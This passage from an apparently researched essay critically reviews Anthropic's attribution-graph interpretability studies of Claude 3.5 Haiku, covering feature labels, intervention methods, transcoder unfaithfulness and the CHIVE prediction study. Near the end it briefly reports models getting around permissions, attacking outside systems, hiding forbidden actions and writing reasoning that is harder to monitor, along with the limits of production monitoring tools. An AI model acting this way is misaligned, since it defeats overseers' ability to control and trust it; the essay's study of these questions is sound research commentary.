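Ameisen and colleagues scored their features automatically with two tests. In the first, Sort Eval, Claude sees the passages that most strongly activate each of two randomly chosen features. It then sees other passages that activate only one of the two and guesses which feature they belong to. In the second, Contrastive Eval, Claude writes pairs of prompts that differ in one key respect. It then sees examples for a feature that is active on only one prompt of a pair and guesses which prompt that is. Scores on both tests improved as the transcoder grew, and cross-layer transcoders scored better than single-layer ones or the model's own neurons.

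Neither test uses a written label. The scores measure whether a feature's examples have enough in common for Claude to recognise the feature, so a feature with a perfect score could still have the wrong name. The scores also improved with size while the "say 'during'" features became more specific, so a better score doesn't mean a broad label fits better.

One reader, commenting on the papers online, found the results slightly concerning. The error on the sorting test was about 10 percent, and the commenter had expected it to be well below 2 percent. The commenter first wrote that 2 percent is the error one would get by perfectly sorting the passages into five equally common categories, then corrected this to 25 categories. The corrected figure follows from a simple formula. With k equal categories, two random features fall into the same one with probability 1/k, and a judge who knows only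 the categories then guesses wrong half the time:

error = 1 / (2k)

For 25 categories this is 2 percent, and for five it is 10 percent. The correction makes 2 percent a more demanding standard than the commenter first thought. It also means Claude's actual error was about what we would expect from a judge who could distinguish only five broad subjects. The commenter noted that some of the errors were probably Claude's own, so the features may be clearer than this suggests. The commenter also thought highly predictive explanations might not be necessary, and looked forward to seeing the method tried in settings with outside checks, such as auditing games.

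Since the sorting test picks its features at random, most pairs probably have little in common. Telling apart two kinds of refusal feature would be much harder. McCann proposes a test for this but doesn't run it. Researchers would choose two features that are often active on the same texts, then collect passages that activate only one of them. A language model would use the label to try to tell the two sets apart. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5, no better than chance.

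Other studies do test written labels, mostly those written by a language model. Overall accuracy can be a poor measure of a label because, as *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) points out, features are inactive far more often than they are active. If a feature is active on one token in a hundred, someone who always predicts that it is inactive will be right 99 percent of the time.

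*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) counts the two kinds of error separately, which is more informative. When its labels predicted that a feature would be active, they were right 85 percent of the time, but they identified only 64 percent of the cases in which the feature was active. The paper attributes this to the labels being based mainly on the strongest examples, while the test also included weaker ones.

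This matters for attribution graphs because a feature may be only weakly active on the prompt being studied. Ameisen and colleagues note that features are often polysemantic at low activity. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that accuracy stays high at all levels of activity for the most interpretable features but falls more sharply for the others. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that labels for transcoder features remained more accurate at low activity than labels for sparse autoencoder features. That study didn't test Haiku's transcoder, but its result gives some reason to expect fewer errors of this kind there.

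People can use good labels to predict fairly accurately when a feature will be active. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of features and predicted whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their averaged predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages. In the other three, the feature was active when the experts expected it not to be. This result is close to a best case because the researchers drew the features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores.

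Language models make much the same predictions as people. In *C²R* (2026), three human annotators made 450 predictions each, and GPT-5-mini agreed with them 97.3 percent of the time. The resulting feature scores agreed less closely, with a correlation of 0.74.

*From Input to Output* (2026) measured agreement between two interpretability researchers who rated interpretations of the same 40 features. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.84 on whether an interpretation was plausible. They agreed less on which of three labels described how a feature's input relates to its output, choosing the same label in 70 percent of cases and scoring 0.58. The mistake with "6 plus 9" was similar, since it came from confusing what the feature responds to with what comes next.

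These studies measure how well people apply or judge labels they are given. They do not show how often two people would write the same label from the same passages, or how accurate the labels in the Haiku diagrams are.

### Rough labels and public examples

Lindsey and colleagues call their labels rough and rely on the published passages for the detail. Readers can use these passages to catch a label that doesn't match them or a box that contains features with little in common. But this wouldn't have caught the mistake with "6 plus 9", because the passages fitted the wrong label too. Finding a mistake like that requires testing the feature on other inputs, which outsiders can't do with Haiku.

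The researchers labelled by hand because they generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones. They give no figures for this comparison, which applies to the automatic labels available by early 2025. Human labels could still be wrong, and the researchers made their mistakes on addition while labelling by hand. They suggest that finer distinctions may require "superhuman" automatic methods.

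The researchers' best defence is that even imperfect labels let them find significant structure in the graphs. This defence is weaker for more precise claims. In the Dallas study, the label "Texas" only has to distinguish one state from others, so it matters little whether a feature in the group is mainly about Texan law or Texan landmarks. In the addition study, even a slightly wrong label would have removed a step from the explanation.

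The Haiku study's account of refusal needs more precise labels than its account of the Dallas example. Lindsey and colleagues find evidence that the model has a general feature for harmful requests, which it builds during later training from features for specific kinds of harm. The connections partly support this, because the general feature receives input from features for many kinds of harm. But those features also have hand-written labels, and passages alone can't establish that a feature is general. Anthropic could test the claim more directly by writing several hundred harmful requests of different kinds and recording how often the general feature is active on each kind.

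## What the intervention experiments confirm

Anthropic's main answer to doubts about selection and labels is that its researchers changed features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself and saw the effects they had predicted from their graphs. Testing the original model matters because a replacement model can produce the same outputs and still work differently inside, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out.

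Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured any effects. They give the most weight to changes in Haiku's answers, which the test procedure doesn't guarantee. How much the tests confirm beyond that depends on how the researchers ran them.

### Constrained patching

Cross-layer features are awkward to change because each one writes to many layers. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, layer 2's output may help produce layer 3's output. If researchers added the feature's contribution to both layers while the model ran, they would count some of its effect twice, and over many layers the excess could become large.

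Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a two-run procedure called constrained patching. They first run the model normally and record every MLP output. In the second run, they reuse those outputs up to a chosen layer ℓ, adjusted for the change made to the selected features, and let the later layers run as usual.

If a feature has activation a and the researchers multiply it by m, the MLP output at each patched layer k becomes

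y′(k) = y(k) + (m − 1) · a · d(k)

Here y(k) is the recorded output and d(k) is what the feature writes to layer k per unit of activation. Setting m to 0 removes the feature's contribution, and setting m to −1 reverses its sign.

Because the MLP outputs up to layer ℓ come from the recording, the change can't cause further MLP changes before that point. In their experiments, Ameisen and colleagues also keep the attention patterns from the first run, so their results leave out any effect a feature has on where the model attends.

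An alternative method, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the patched layers and so includes knock-on effects within them. But it has to convert repeatedly between the model's activity and the transcoder's features, and errors can build up. Anthropic's researchers prefer constrained patching for testing particular edges in a graph.

### Effects that hold by construction

Constrained patching guarantees some of the effects that a graph predicts. With attention fixed, multiplying the activation of feature s by m changes the input of a later feature t by

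change in input = (m − 1) · a_s · w(s→t)

Multiplying the activation of feature s by m changes the input of feature t by the edge from s to t times (m − 1). If the edge is 2, reversing s (m = −1) changes the input of t by −4. The test uses the same numbers as the graph, so disagreement between them would be surprising. Ameisen and colleagues say that experiments like these are "nearly forced" to confirm direct effects, and that agreement is certain when the intervention ends at the target feature's own layer.

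Intervention experiments are most informative about a feature's indirect effects. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. When researchers suppress A, B is almost certain to fall, so they learn more from checking whether C also falls and the word becomes less likely. According to Lindsey and colleagues, these later effects may not appear, either because a mechanism missing from the graph overwhelms them or because the indirect route does not exist in the original model.

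In the Dallas graph, a direct edge runs from the Dallas features to the Texas features, so the drop in the Texas features when the researchers suppressed the Dallas features is weak evidence. The change in Haiku's answer from Austin to other state capitals is much stronger evidence, because the procedure didn't force Haiku to name any particular city.

### The group, the layer and the strength

Even with labels and groups settled in advance, the researchers had considerable freedom in how they ran each test. They usually changed whole groups of features at once. If suppressing a group of six changes the answer, any one of the six might have caused most of that change, and the others might not belong in the group.

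Group size also affects the result of an intervention. In the small research model's acronym graph, the group that promotes D as the next letter has six features, while the group that promotes A as the second letter has one. Reversing that one feature had only a minor effect on the answer, but setting it to −5 times its original activation had a clear effect.

Anthropic's researchers also typically tried ending each intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Trying several makes sense. In the acronym graph, for example, the features for "Analytics" influence the answer mainly through groups in layer 13 and later. If the intervention extends past those groups, they can't respond to it, and the effect shrinks. But the largest of several results will tend to overstate the typical one. Researchers could estimate the overstatement by running the same search on matched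 random features, like those *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses as controls.

The interventions sometimes pushed features far outside their normal range. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced antonym features with synonym features, they set the synonym features to six times their activation on an ordinary synonym prompt, although about four times was enough to change the answer in all three languages. Activations that strong would rarely if ever occur in normal use, so the experiment leaves it unclear what the features do at their usual levels.

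Suppressing a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its activation removes the feature and also gives the model the opposite signal. A changed answer therefore doesn't show that the model needed the feature. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of intervention strengths "somewhat ad-hoc". They suspect they have to overcompensate because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

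This is plausible. If Haiku also represents Texas through features outside the Texas group, or in the part of its activity that the transcoder misses, removing the group would leave some of the signal in place. But researchers would also need extra strength if the group played only a small role. A curve showing the effect at every strength, including complete removal, would be more informative than one successful setting.

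### A wrong answer in addition

Haiku correctly completes 36 + 59 with 95. The graph shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the total. When the researchers reversed the features for a first number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was 8, as if Haiku had added 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9.

By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should make Haiku add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report this result and warn readers to treat "such numerology" with some skepticism.

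Both results support the claim that Haiku handles the last digit separately from the approximate size, because only the last digit changed in each case. The failure counts against the more detailed claim that Haiku uses one digit twice. If the researchers had tested only the 6, that claim would have looked convincing.

### Agreement across whole graphs

Ameisen and colleagues also ran tests that didn't depend on choosing an interesting group. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured the change in the features after it. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.72, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The graphs were therefore fairly good at predicting which effects would be large.

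The test's design weakens this figure as evidence in two ways. The test ignored the signs of effects, so it couldn't detect when the graph showed one feature promoting another that it actually suppressed. It also used constrained patching over three layers, which guarantees some of the agreement for direct effects within those layers.

Another test compared the replacement model with the original more broadly. The researchers made the same change in both, after correcting the replacement model to match the original on the prompt, and measured how the change spread. One layer later, the results had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity measures whether two changes point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same. If c is the cosine similarity and r is the size of the replacement model's change relative to the original's,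 then

error = 1 + r² − 2 · r · c

With c at 0.8 and r at 1, the error is 0.4. The two figures therefore fit a change that is about the right size but about 37 degrees off in direction, which is reasonable agreement for a single layer.

The errors compound over later layers. The direction of the replacement model's change gets worse gradually, but its size can become badly wrong. If the change were three times too large, the error would be 5.2 even with the same cosine similarity of 0.8. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size, so adding features doesn't solve the problem. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors arise because the replacement model holds fixed the factors that the original model uses to rescale its activity between layers.

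From measurements on a small research model, Anthropic's researchers conclude that their graphs predict the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later and much worse many layers later. Results for Haiku could differ. The measurements are still compatible with the successful interventions on Haiku, which mostly tested coarse predictions, such as whether a group of features would go up or down. A graph can get such directions right and still be unreliable about the exact effect of one feature many layers later.

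### A cause with the wrong label

Interventions are best at testing whether a group of features affects the answer. A diagram also includes at least two other claims. One is that the group's label describes what the features represent, and another is that the model reaches the answer by the path shown. A successful intervention therefore does not necessarily confirm the whole diagram.

The "6 plus 9" feature that the researchers first labelled as "sum ends in 5" is a good example. The usual kinds of intervention would probably not have exposed the mistake, because both labels predict the same results in the first two of these experiments:

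| Experiment | Prediction from "6 plus 9" | Prediction from "sum ends in 5" |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the feature on 36 + 59 | A last digit of 5 becomes less likely | A last digit of 5 becomes less likely |
| In the journal citation, swap it for the feature active on 9 + 9 | The year ends in 8 | The year ends in 8 |
| Suppress the feature on 12 + 13 | No effect, because the feature is inactive | A last digit of 5 becomes less likely |

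Lindsey and colleagues ran the citation swap and got the year 1998. They would have expected that result even if they had mislabelled the replacement feature in the same way, as "sum ends in 8". The feature does affect the answer, but the wrong label would also have left a step out of the drawn path.

Only the third experiment distinguishes between the labels. To run a similar experiment on a feature labelled "harmful request", someone would first have to think of a rival description and then write prompts that fit only one of the two.

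The path from a feature to the answer can also remain uncertain when the feature's label is well supported. The synonym swap is good evidence that the features represent what their labels indicate, and it shows that they matter to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues think the antonym features lead from "small" to "large" by changing where the model attends. The graph can't show this and the swap doesn't establish it, so the link, which they drew as a dotted line, remains a hypothesis.

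The Texas–California swap supports more of its diagram, because Haiku answered with the capital of each new place that was swapped in. It shows that Haiku can use information about the state, but not how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

### When the replacement model takes a shortcut

A transcoder can reproduce a model's activity by a different method from the one the model uses, a problem that Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic unfaithfulness. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) examines this with a very simple network that calculates the absolute value of each number in a list separately. A transcoder trained on random lists learned the same method.

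Olah then made one list, with a 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that recognised this whole list and produced its answer. The original network had no such feature. The transcoder's training penalises active features, and using one feature for the whole list incurs a smaller penalty than using three.

The transcoder gives the right output for the repeated list, but a small change to the input reveals the difference. Slightly lowering the first number changes only the first output in the original network, whereas the memorised feature makes all three change in the transcoder. Olah found that also training the transcoder to match the network's responses to such changes largely removed the false feature. He describes the work as very preliminary, and notes that transcoders for real models are more constrained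 because they have to match the model's activity at every layer.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a test on a two-layer network that was built by hand, so its exact workings were known. The first layer checks whether the first two of four inputs differ and whether the last two differ. The second layer uses those results to decide whether both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly without any second-layer features, because its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly. The second step did appear when each layer had its own separately trained transcoder.

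A LessWrong post on the same work traces the problem to the training penalty. The penalty on a feature grows with the combined length of everything it writes. If a feature writes to four layers with a length of 1 in each, the combined length is √4, or 2, whereas four separate features would have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature writes to later layers than when new features become active there. The Haiku transcoder's penalty also uses this combined length. When a commenter tried one obvious fix on Qwen 3, adding up the lengths separately, the distribution of active features across layers changed little.

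The same post gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, which has memorised a common software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". A graph from separate transcoders shows general features for lists of present-tense verbs working with features for words about selling. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, the model predicted "selling" instead, and the same intervention had a similar effect on a licence they had made up. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to these features and makes the prediction look like pure memorisation. The researchers acknowledge they can't be certain which graph is closer to the truth.

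In the Dallas example, the transcoder's tendency to skip steps could hide two-step reasoning, but it is unlikely to have produced a false intermediate step through Texas. The direct edge from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because a skipped step would look just like a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues claim that Haiku uses both routes, but the evidence is stronger for the route through Texas.

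A transcoder that reconstructs a model's activity more accurately doesn't necessarily explain the model's behaviour better. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a reduced set of Gemma 3 4B's own neurons, with a small trained correction, matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn to reproduce evidently doesn't affect what the model does.

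### Several circuits for one behaviour

A successful intervention rules out some explanations of a model's behaviour but may leave several, and even a circuit that passes every test might not be the only one that does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for researchers to list every competing explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. In intervention tests, where the researchers swapped internal values between inputs, more than one algorithm predicted every result correctly.

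Selecting parts of a network can itself create a circuit that seems to explain something. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, another LessWrong post, cites earlier work in which researchers got good results on vision tasks by switching off selected parts of a network whose weights were random. The network had learned nothing, so the good results must have come from the selection. This risk is greater for methods that search for a subset of parts that performs well than for attribution graphs, which prune by calculated influence.

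Recent studies of language models disagree about how much these alternatives matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It found circuits that had different parts but were interchangeable, which suggests that they are samples of the same mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied the analysis, using choices that a careful researcher could defend, and found circuits that were not interchangeable. If that result is typical, a researcher's choices affect the explanation as well as the list of parts. It isn't yet known whether circuits made of transcoder features have the same problem.

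*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) comes closer to how Lindsey and colleagues test their groups. In language models from three families, it tested every possible subset of the kind of neuron group a researcher would report. Alternative subsets were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Haiku gave "Austin" a probability of 98 percent, so the Dallas example would be among the safer cases if the pattern also holds for features.

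Setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with those from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. Most of the suppression tests on Haiku used negative multiples instead, so a group that matters in those tests might not matter under either of the other methods.

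## Whether "biology" claims more understanding than was reached

Even a circuit that passes every intervention test describes only how one model handled one prompt. The title "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" sounds broader, as if researchers had begun to understand how the model works as a whole.

Lindsey and colleagues use the comparison to biology to make fairly modest points. Evolution follows simple rules and produces intricate organisms. Similarly, people write a short training algorithm, and training produces mechanisms that nobody designed, so researchers have to discover how the finished model works. The paper also compares features to cells, the transcoder and its graphs to a microscope, and the links between features to a neuroscientist's wiring diagram of the brain. Lindsey and colleagues expect careful description to come before general theory.

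The comparison between training and evolution is hard to dispute. Even Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that models are complex systems that nobody designed in detail, and they conclude from this that the mechanisms will be difficult to explain.

The comparison between features and cells is much weaker, and the paper cautions in a footnote that it "shouldn't be taken too literally", because cells are well defined while the idea of a feature is still fuzzy and changes as the tools improve. Two biologists with different microscopes should find the same cells in a piece of tissue. But features come from a second network that researchers train, called a transcoder, and a larger transcoder divides the same activity differently, as it did with the features for "during". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts that different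 teams mapped the same model's features and reported different results.

Features may not be the right unit to compare to cells. If Cammarata's work on readable neurons holds up, the "cells" are neurons in the original model. In his post *I Can See Everything* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls this work solid but in some ways overstated. If the basic unit is still in dispute, the cell comparison is a hypothesis about what researchers will eventually find.

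### Planning, metacognition and a mental language

The paper's wording is stronger where it borrows terms from psychology. The paper often hedges these terms with quotation marks or phrases such as "signs of", but they still lead readers to expect certain behaviour in untested cases.

"Planning" fits its evidence best. It is a fair name for the finding from the carrot poem, which is that Haiku represents a likely last word early and that this representation influences the rest of the line. The introduction also describes the model as "considering multiple possibilities", which suggests that it compares candidates and picks one, but the "rabbit" and "habit" features can be active together without any such comparison. Later studies found weaker or less specific planning in most open models, so the word suits Haiku's poem better than it suits language models in general.

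The paper also reports "signs of primitive 'metacognitive' circuits" that let the model know the extent of its own knowledge. The evidence is the group of "can't answer" features from the Michael Jordan question. These features do form a mechanism for deciding whether to answer, but recognising a name is different from knowing a fact about the person. If recognising the name were enough to switch off the refusal, the model would answer questions it ought to decline.

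The same paper says that Haiku lacks "metacognitive" insight into how it adds. The researchers asked it for 36 + 59 and then how it had got 95. Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers' graph for the answer in this conversation showed the same features as for the bare sum, and nothing that matched the method Haiku described. This is compatible with the paper's other statement, which is about whether the model has an answer rather than how it reached it. However, many readers will take "metacognitive" to mean insight into one's own thinking, which the researchers found Haiku lacked when adding.

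The phrase "universal mental language" is supported by more than the overlap between the three graphs for the opposite of "small". Besides the synonym swap, Lindsey and colleagues replaced features for the size of "small" with features for the temperature of "hot", taken from an English prompt. Haiku then gave an opposite of "hot" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features that track the language of the prompt, the answer changed language but kept its meaning. They could therefore change the operation, the word it applied to and the output language separately, which is strong evidence that the three prompts draw on shared concepts.

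"Universal" is harder to defend, because the experiments covered three languages and the researchers found that English has a privileged position. Features for largeness often push more strongly towards "large" or "big" than towards the equivalent words in other languages. Features for English quotation marks add to this indirectly, by suppressing other features that would hold back "large" in English. Elsewhere in the paper, Lindsey and colleagues describe a multilingual representation with English as the default output, which is closer to the data than "universal mental language".

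### One run of a program

In the joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues apply the term "execution trace" to attribution graphs. The term comes from programming, where it means a record of the steps a program took on one input. If a program that returns the absolute value of a number is given 5, the trace shows that it checked the sign and returned 5. The instruction for negative numbers didn't run, so it isn't in the trace, and a reader would have to guess that it exists. A single graph is closer to a record of one event than to a biologist's explanation of how cells divide, which describes a process that recurs in countless cells.

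Addition shows the difference best because researchers have two accounts of it. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, features for "add something near 57" lead to features for a sum near 92, while the last digit comes from the lookup-table feature for "6 plus 9".

The other account is the number helix, which the joint review credits to Kantamneni and colleagues. A helix rises steadily while it goes round in a circle. Suppose that one turn covers ten numbers. The height then gives a number's rough size and the angle gives its last digit:

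angle of n = 36° × n

A number ending in 6 is at 216° and a number ending in 9 is at 324°. The two angles add up to 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, and 180° is the position of 5. A network that stores each angle as a sine and a cosine could combine them using the standard formulas:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

In this simplified version, the same two formulas work for every pair of digits, while a lookup table needs 55 entries even if the order of the digits doesn't matter. Both methods give the right last digit for every sum, so we can't tell from the model's answers which one it uses.

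The lookup tables may come from the transcoder, since the reviewers say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. For example, a transcoder could turn ten positions on a circle into ten separate features. Each graph might then be accurate for its own prompt but still not show the reader that the model arranges these positions in a circle.

This doesn't prove that Haiku's graph is wrong. Different models may add in different ways, and the two accounts may be more alike than they seem, since a helix with ten numbers per turn would also separate rough size from the last digit. Interventions should distinguish them. Damaging one entry in a lookup table should affect only sums with that entry's digits, while rotating the whole circle should shift the last digit of every sum.

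The addition study also goes further than most of the paper in connecting separate runs. Besides the 10,000 sums and the journal citation, Lindsey and colleagues examined the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku completes with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9". When the context shows there is more to calculate, they also feed into features that represent 9 as an intermediate result. The researchers call this "suggestive of a general strategy" for reusing the same parts in different calculations. They leave to future work the question of how the model recognises that a table or a citation calls for addition.

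According to the joint review, researchers often discover structures such as the helix by studying many related prompts together. The reviewers propose automatically merging graphs from several prompts, or training replacement models that preserve relationships between inputs. Either approach would bring graphs closer to describing an algorithm.

The gap between a trace and an algorithm matters most for safety, where the worry is how a model will behave on inputs nobody has tried. Lindsey and colleagues themselves treat a clean result as only weak evidence of safety. The paper doesn't report how often its graphs miss a problem, which is what a doctor would need to know about a blood test before deciding how far to rely on a negative result.

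### Biology, or physics

There is still a good case for the "biology" framing. Biologists described organisms long before they could explain them, and nobody thinks researchers have to understand life before their field can be called biology. On this reading, the title describes what the researchers were doing, not how much they had achieved.

Researchers from four other organisations adopted the analogy in the joint review. They argue that studying a model is more like natural science than engineering, because a model's mechanisms emerge without anyone intending them. They also count careful study of a model's outputs as biology, since genetics and the theory of evolution began with traits and behaviour that people could observe from outside. Biologists work at several levels, from molecules to ecosystems, and use whichever level helps them predict a disease or develop a medicine. A partial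 account of a model's circuits could be useful in the same way, alongside other partial accounts.

The reviewers distinguish building microscopes from doing biology with them. They think the field's tools, though imperfect, can now answer many important questions, and they want researchers to spend more time using them.

The Haiku study also doesn't fully meet the standard implied by the analogy to biology. Descriptive science can do without a theory, but it depends heavily on how researchers collect their specimens. Cataloguing finch beaks, the reviewers' own example, was valuable because it recorded variation across many birds. The Haiku study describes a small number of cases, chosen partly because they were easy to see, and other scientists can't examine the same model.

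Some researchers prefer physics as the model. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities such as pressure and temperature describe much of its behaviour. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) points out that people knew steam engines worked long before they understood why, and that the effort to explain them led to thermodynamics. The equivalent for language models would be a small number of laws that hold for any network design. Such laws seem possible because networks with different designs appear to follow similar paths during training, and a simple linear map can often translate between their internal representations.

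Statistical laws like those of thermodynamics would answer the complaint that a graph covers only one prompt, but they might be much less useful for finding a particular fault. A single cleverly worded sentence can sometimes get past a model's safeguards, and a quantity averaged over millions of parameters is unlikely to reflect that. Such laws would be poorly suited to explaining why Haiku wrote "rabbit". Biology and physics also overlap, since some biologists already study brains with the mathematics of statistical physics.

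### The public version

In January 2026, MIT Technology Review published a feature about researchers who study language models as if they were unfamiliar organisms. TechSpot's summary of it quotes no success rates, but it doesn't suggest that the problem is solved. It begins by saying that engineers don't fully understand the models they build, reports the view of Anthropic's Josh Batson that models are grown more than built, and ends by saying that no current tool fully explains them. In the summary, the comparison with living things mostly conveys how little people know about the models.

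TechSpot's summary is too confident in its details. It reports that researchers can localise concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, to "particular regions inside a model". This makes a model sound like a brain with labelled areas, when the features in question are spread across many neurons. The summary also describes an experiment in which a model used different mechanisms for the statements that bananas are yellow and that bananas are red, and says that this helps explain why models contradict themselves. That may be right, but the summary doesn't give enough evidence to generalise from one pair of statements to contradictions in general. The biological framing encourages this kind of generalisation, because people expect what is true of one specimen to be true of the species.

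### Prediction as a test of understanding

Someone who understands why a model did something should be able to predict what it would do in slightly different circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test interpretability tools. The researchers belong to Anthropic and its fellowship programme, so they had good reason to want the tools to work.

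The CHIVE system (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the proposed explanation of the behaviour.

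In one case, an investigator asked Google's open model Gemma-3-27B to explain a 50-line script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names evidently caused the error, since it occurred in only 1 of 30 responses when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

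The researchers turned each investigation into claims that a particular edit changes a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by no more than 15. Renaming the parameters changed it by 83 points. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five queries to a tool that reads the target model's internal activity:

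- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activity at a chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features at each token, with automatically written labels.

None of the tools helped. Opus predicted the results as well from the conversation alone as it did with the tools, whether the target was Gemma-3-27B or the smaller Qwen3-8B. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 adjust the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this didn't help either.

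CHIVE didn't test attribution graphs, so it doesn't measure their value directly. Its results do suggest that the graphs would have to supply the connection between the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. The tested tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both, but rarely how they were connected. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6 percent of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour. The edges of an attribution graph represent what influenced what. Karvonen and colleagues list the lack of access to weights or circuits as one possible reason for the tools' failure. It's also possible that the information is present in the activity and current tools miss it.

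Running graphs through the same test would be difficult. Gemma's mistaken "9" would make a good target token, but a 50-line script is far longer than the prompts Lindsey's team had managed to trace. In another CHIVE case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" in the prompt led a model to turn a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline, and no single word of that story is the obvious target.

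The Haiku interventions also tested predictions, some of them impressive. When the researchers swapped Texas for California inside the model, they expected it to answer "Sacramento", and it did. CHIVE instead tests predictions about changes to the prompt, which are what a model encounters in ordinary use. It excludes interventions because they would come too close to running the experiment itself. A graph could correctly predict the effects of interventions and still be little help in predicting the effects of prompt changes.

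Karvonen and colleagues also question whether such tools are needed to suggest hypotheses. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of a behaviour, including one where a model planned its rhyme in a couplet. In every case, Opus 4.8 could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the argument that these tools find what nobody would think of. The rhyme case is a poor example, though, because Opus 4.8 is a much later model and may well have learned about rhyme planning from the published study.

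Prediction is a limited test of understanding. Models trained on CHIVE's results became much better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour. Another model trained on the same data predicted those changes just as well, so there was no sign that a model had special access to its own workings. Good prediction evidently doesn't require a mechanistic explanation. But if an explanation doesn't improve prediction at all, it's fair to question how much it explains.

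In their summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of the behaviours were simple and that the tools had helped in earlier tests on models with deliberately implanted secrets. Anthropic's own safety reports usually rely on such tools for harder questions, such as whether a model regarded getting around a permission as legitimate. A finding that it did is reassuring only if it implies something about behaviour as well as belief, namely that the model would have held back if it had thought the action illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment supports them. The terms "planning" and "metacognitive" should be treated the same way, since both imply something about what the model would do if circumstances changed.

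### After the complete explanation

The team that chose the word "biology" has since given up full explanation as its main aim. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving easier. Anthropic already uses such translation tools as a basis for monitoring models in production, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

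Much of the urgency comes from changes in the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team now has to explain incidents that include attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. A description of how a model adds two numbers is little help in explaining such an incident within days.

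The 2025 paper's first author now puts other work ahead of a complete anatomy, which counts against reading the paper as the first part of one. The change doesn't discredit any circuit in the paper, and it fits the joint review's picture of biology, in which scientists move to another level of description when the smallest parts aren't informative enough.

The psychological vocabulary has stayed, and it now matters more. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The natural-language autoencoder, an obvious tool for answering that question, is one of the three tools that failed to improve predictions in CHIVE. An investigator who reads a motive in its output therefore still needs to change the circumstances and see whether the model acts differently.

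## Expert time per graph and what automation can take over

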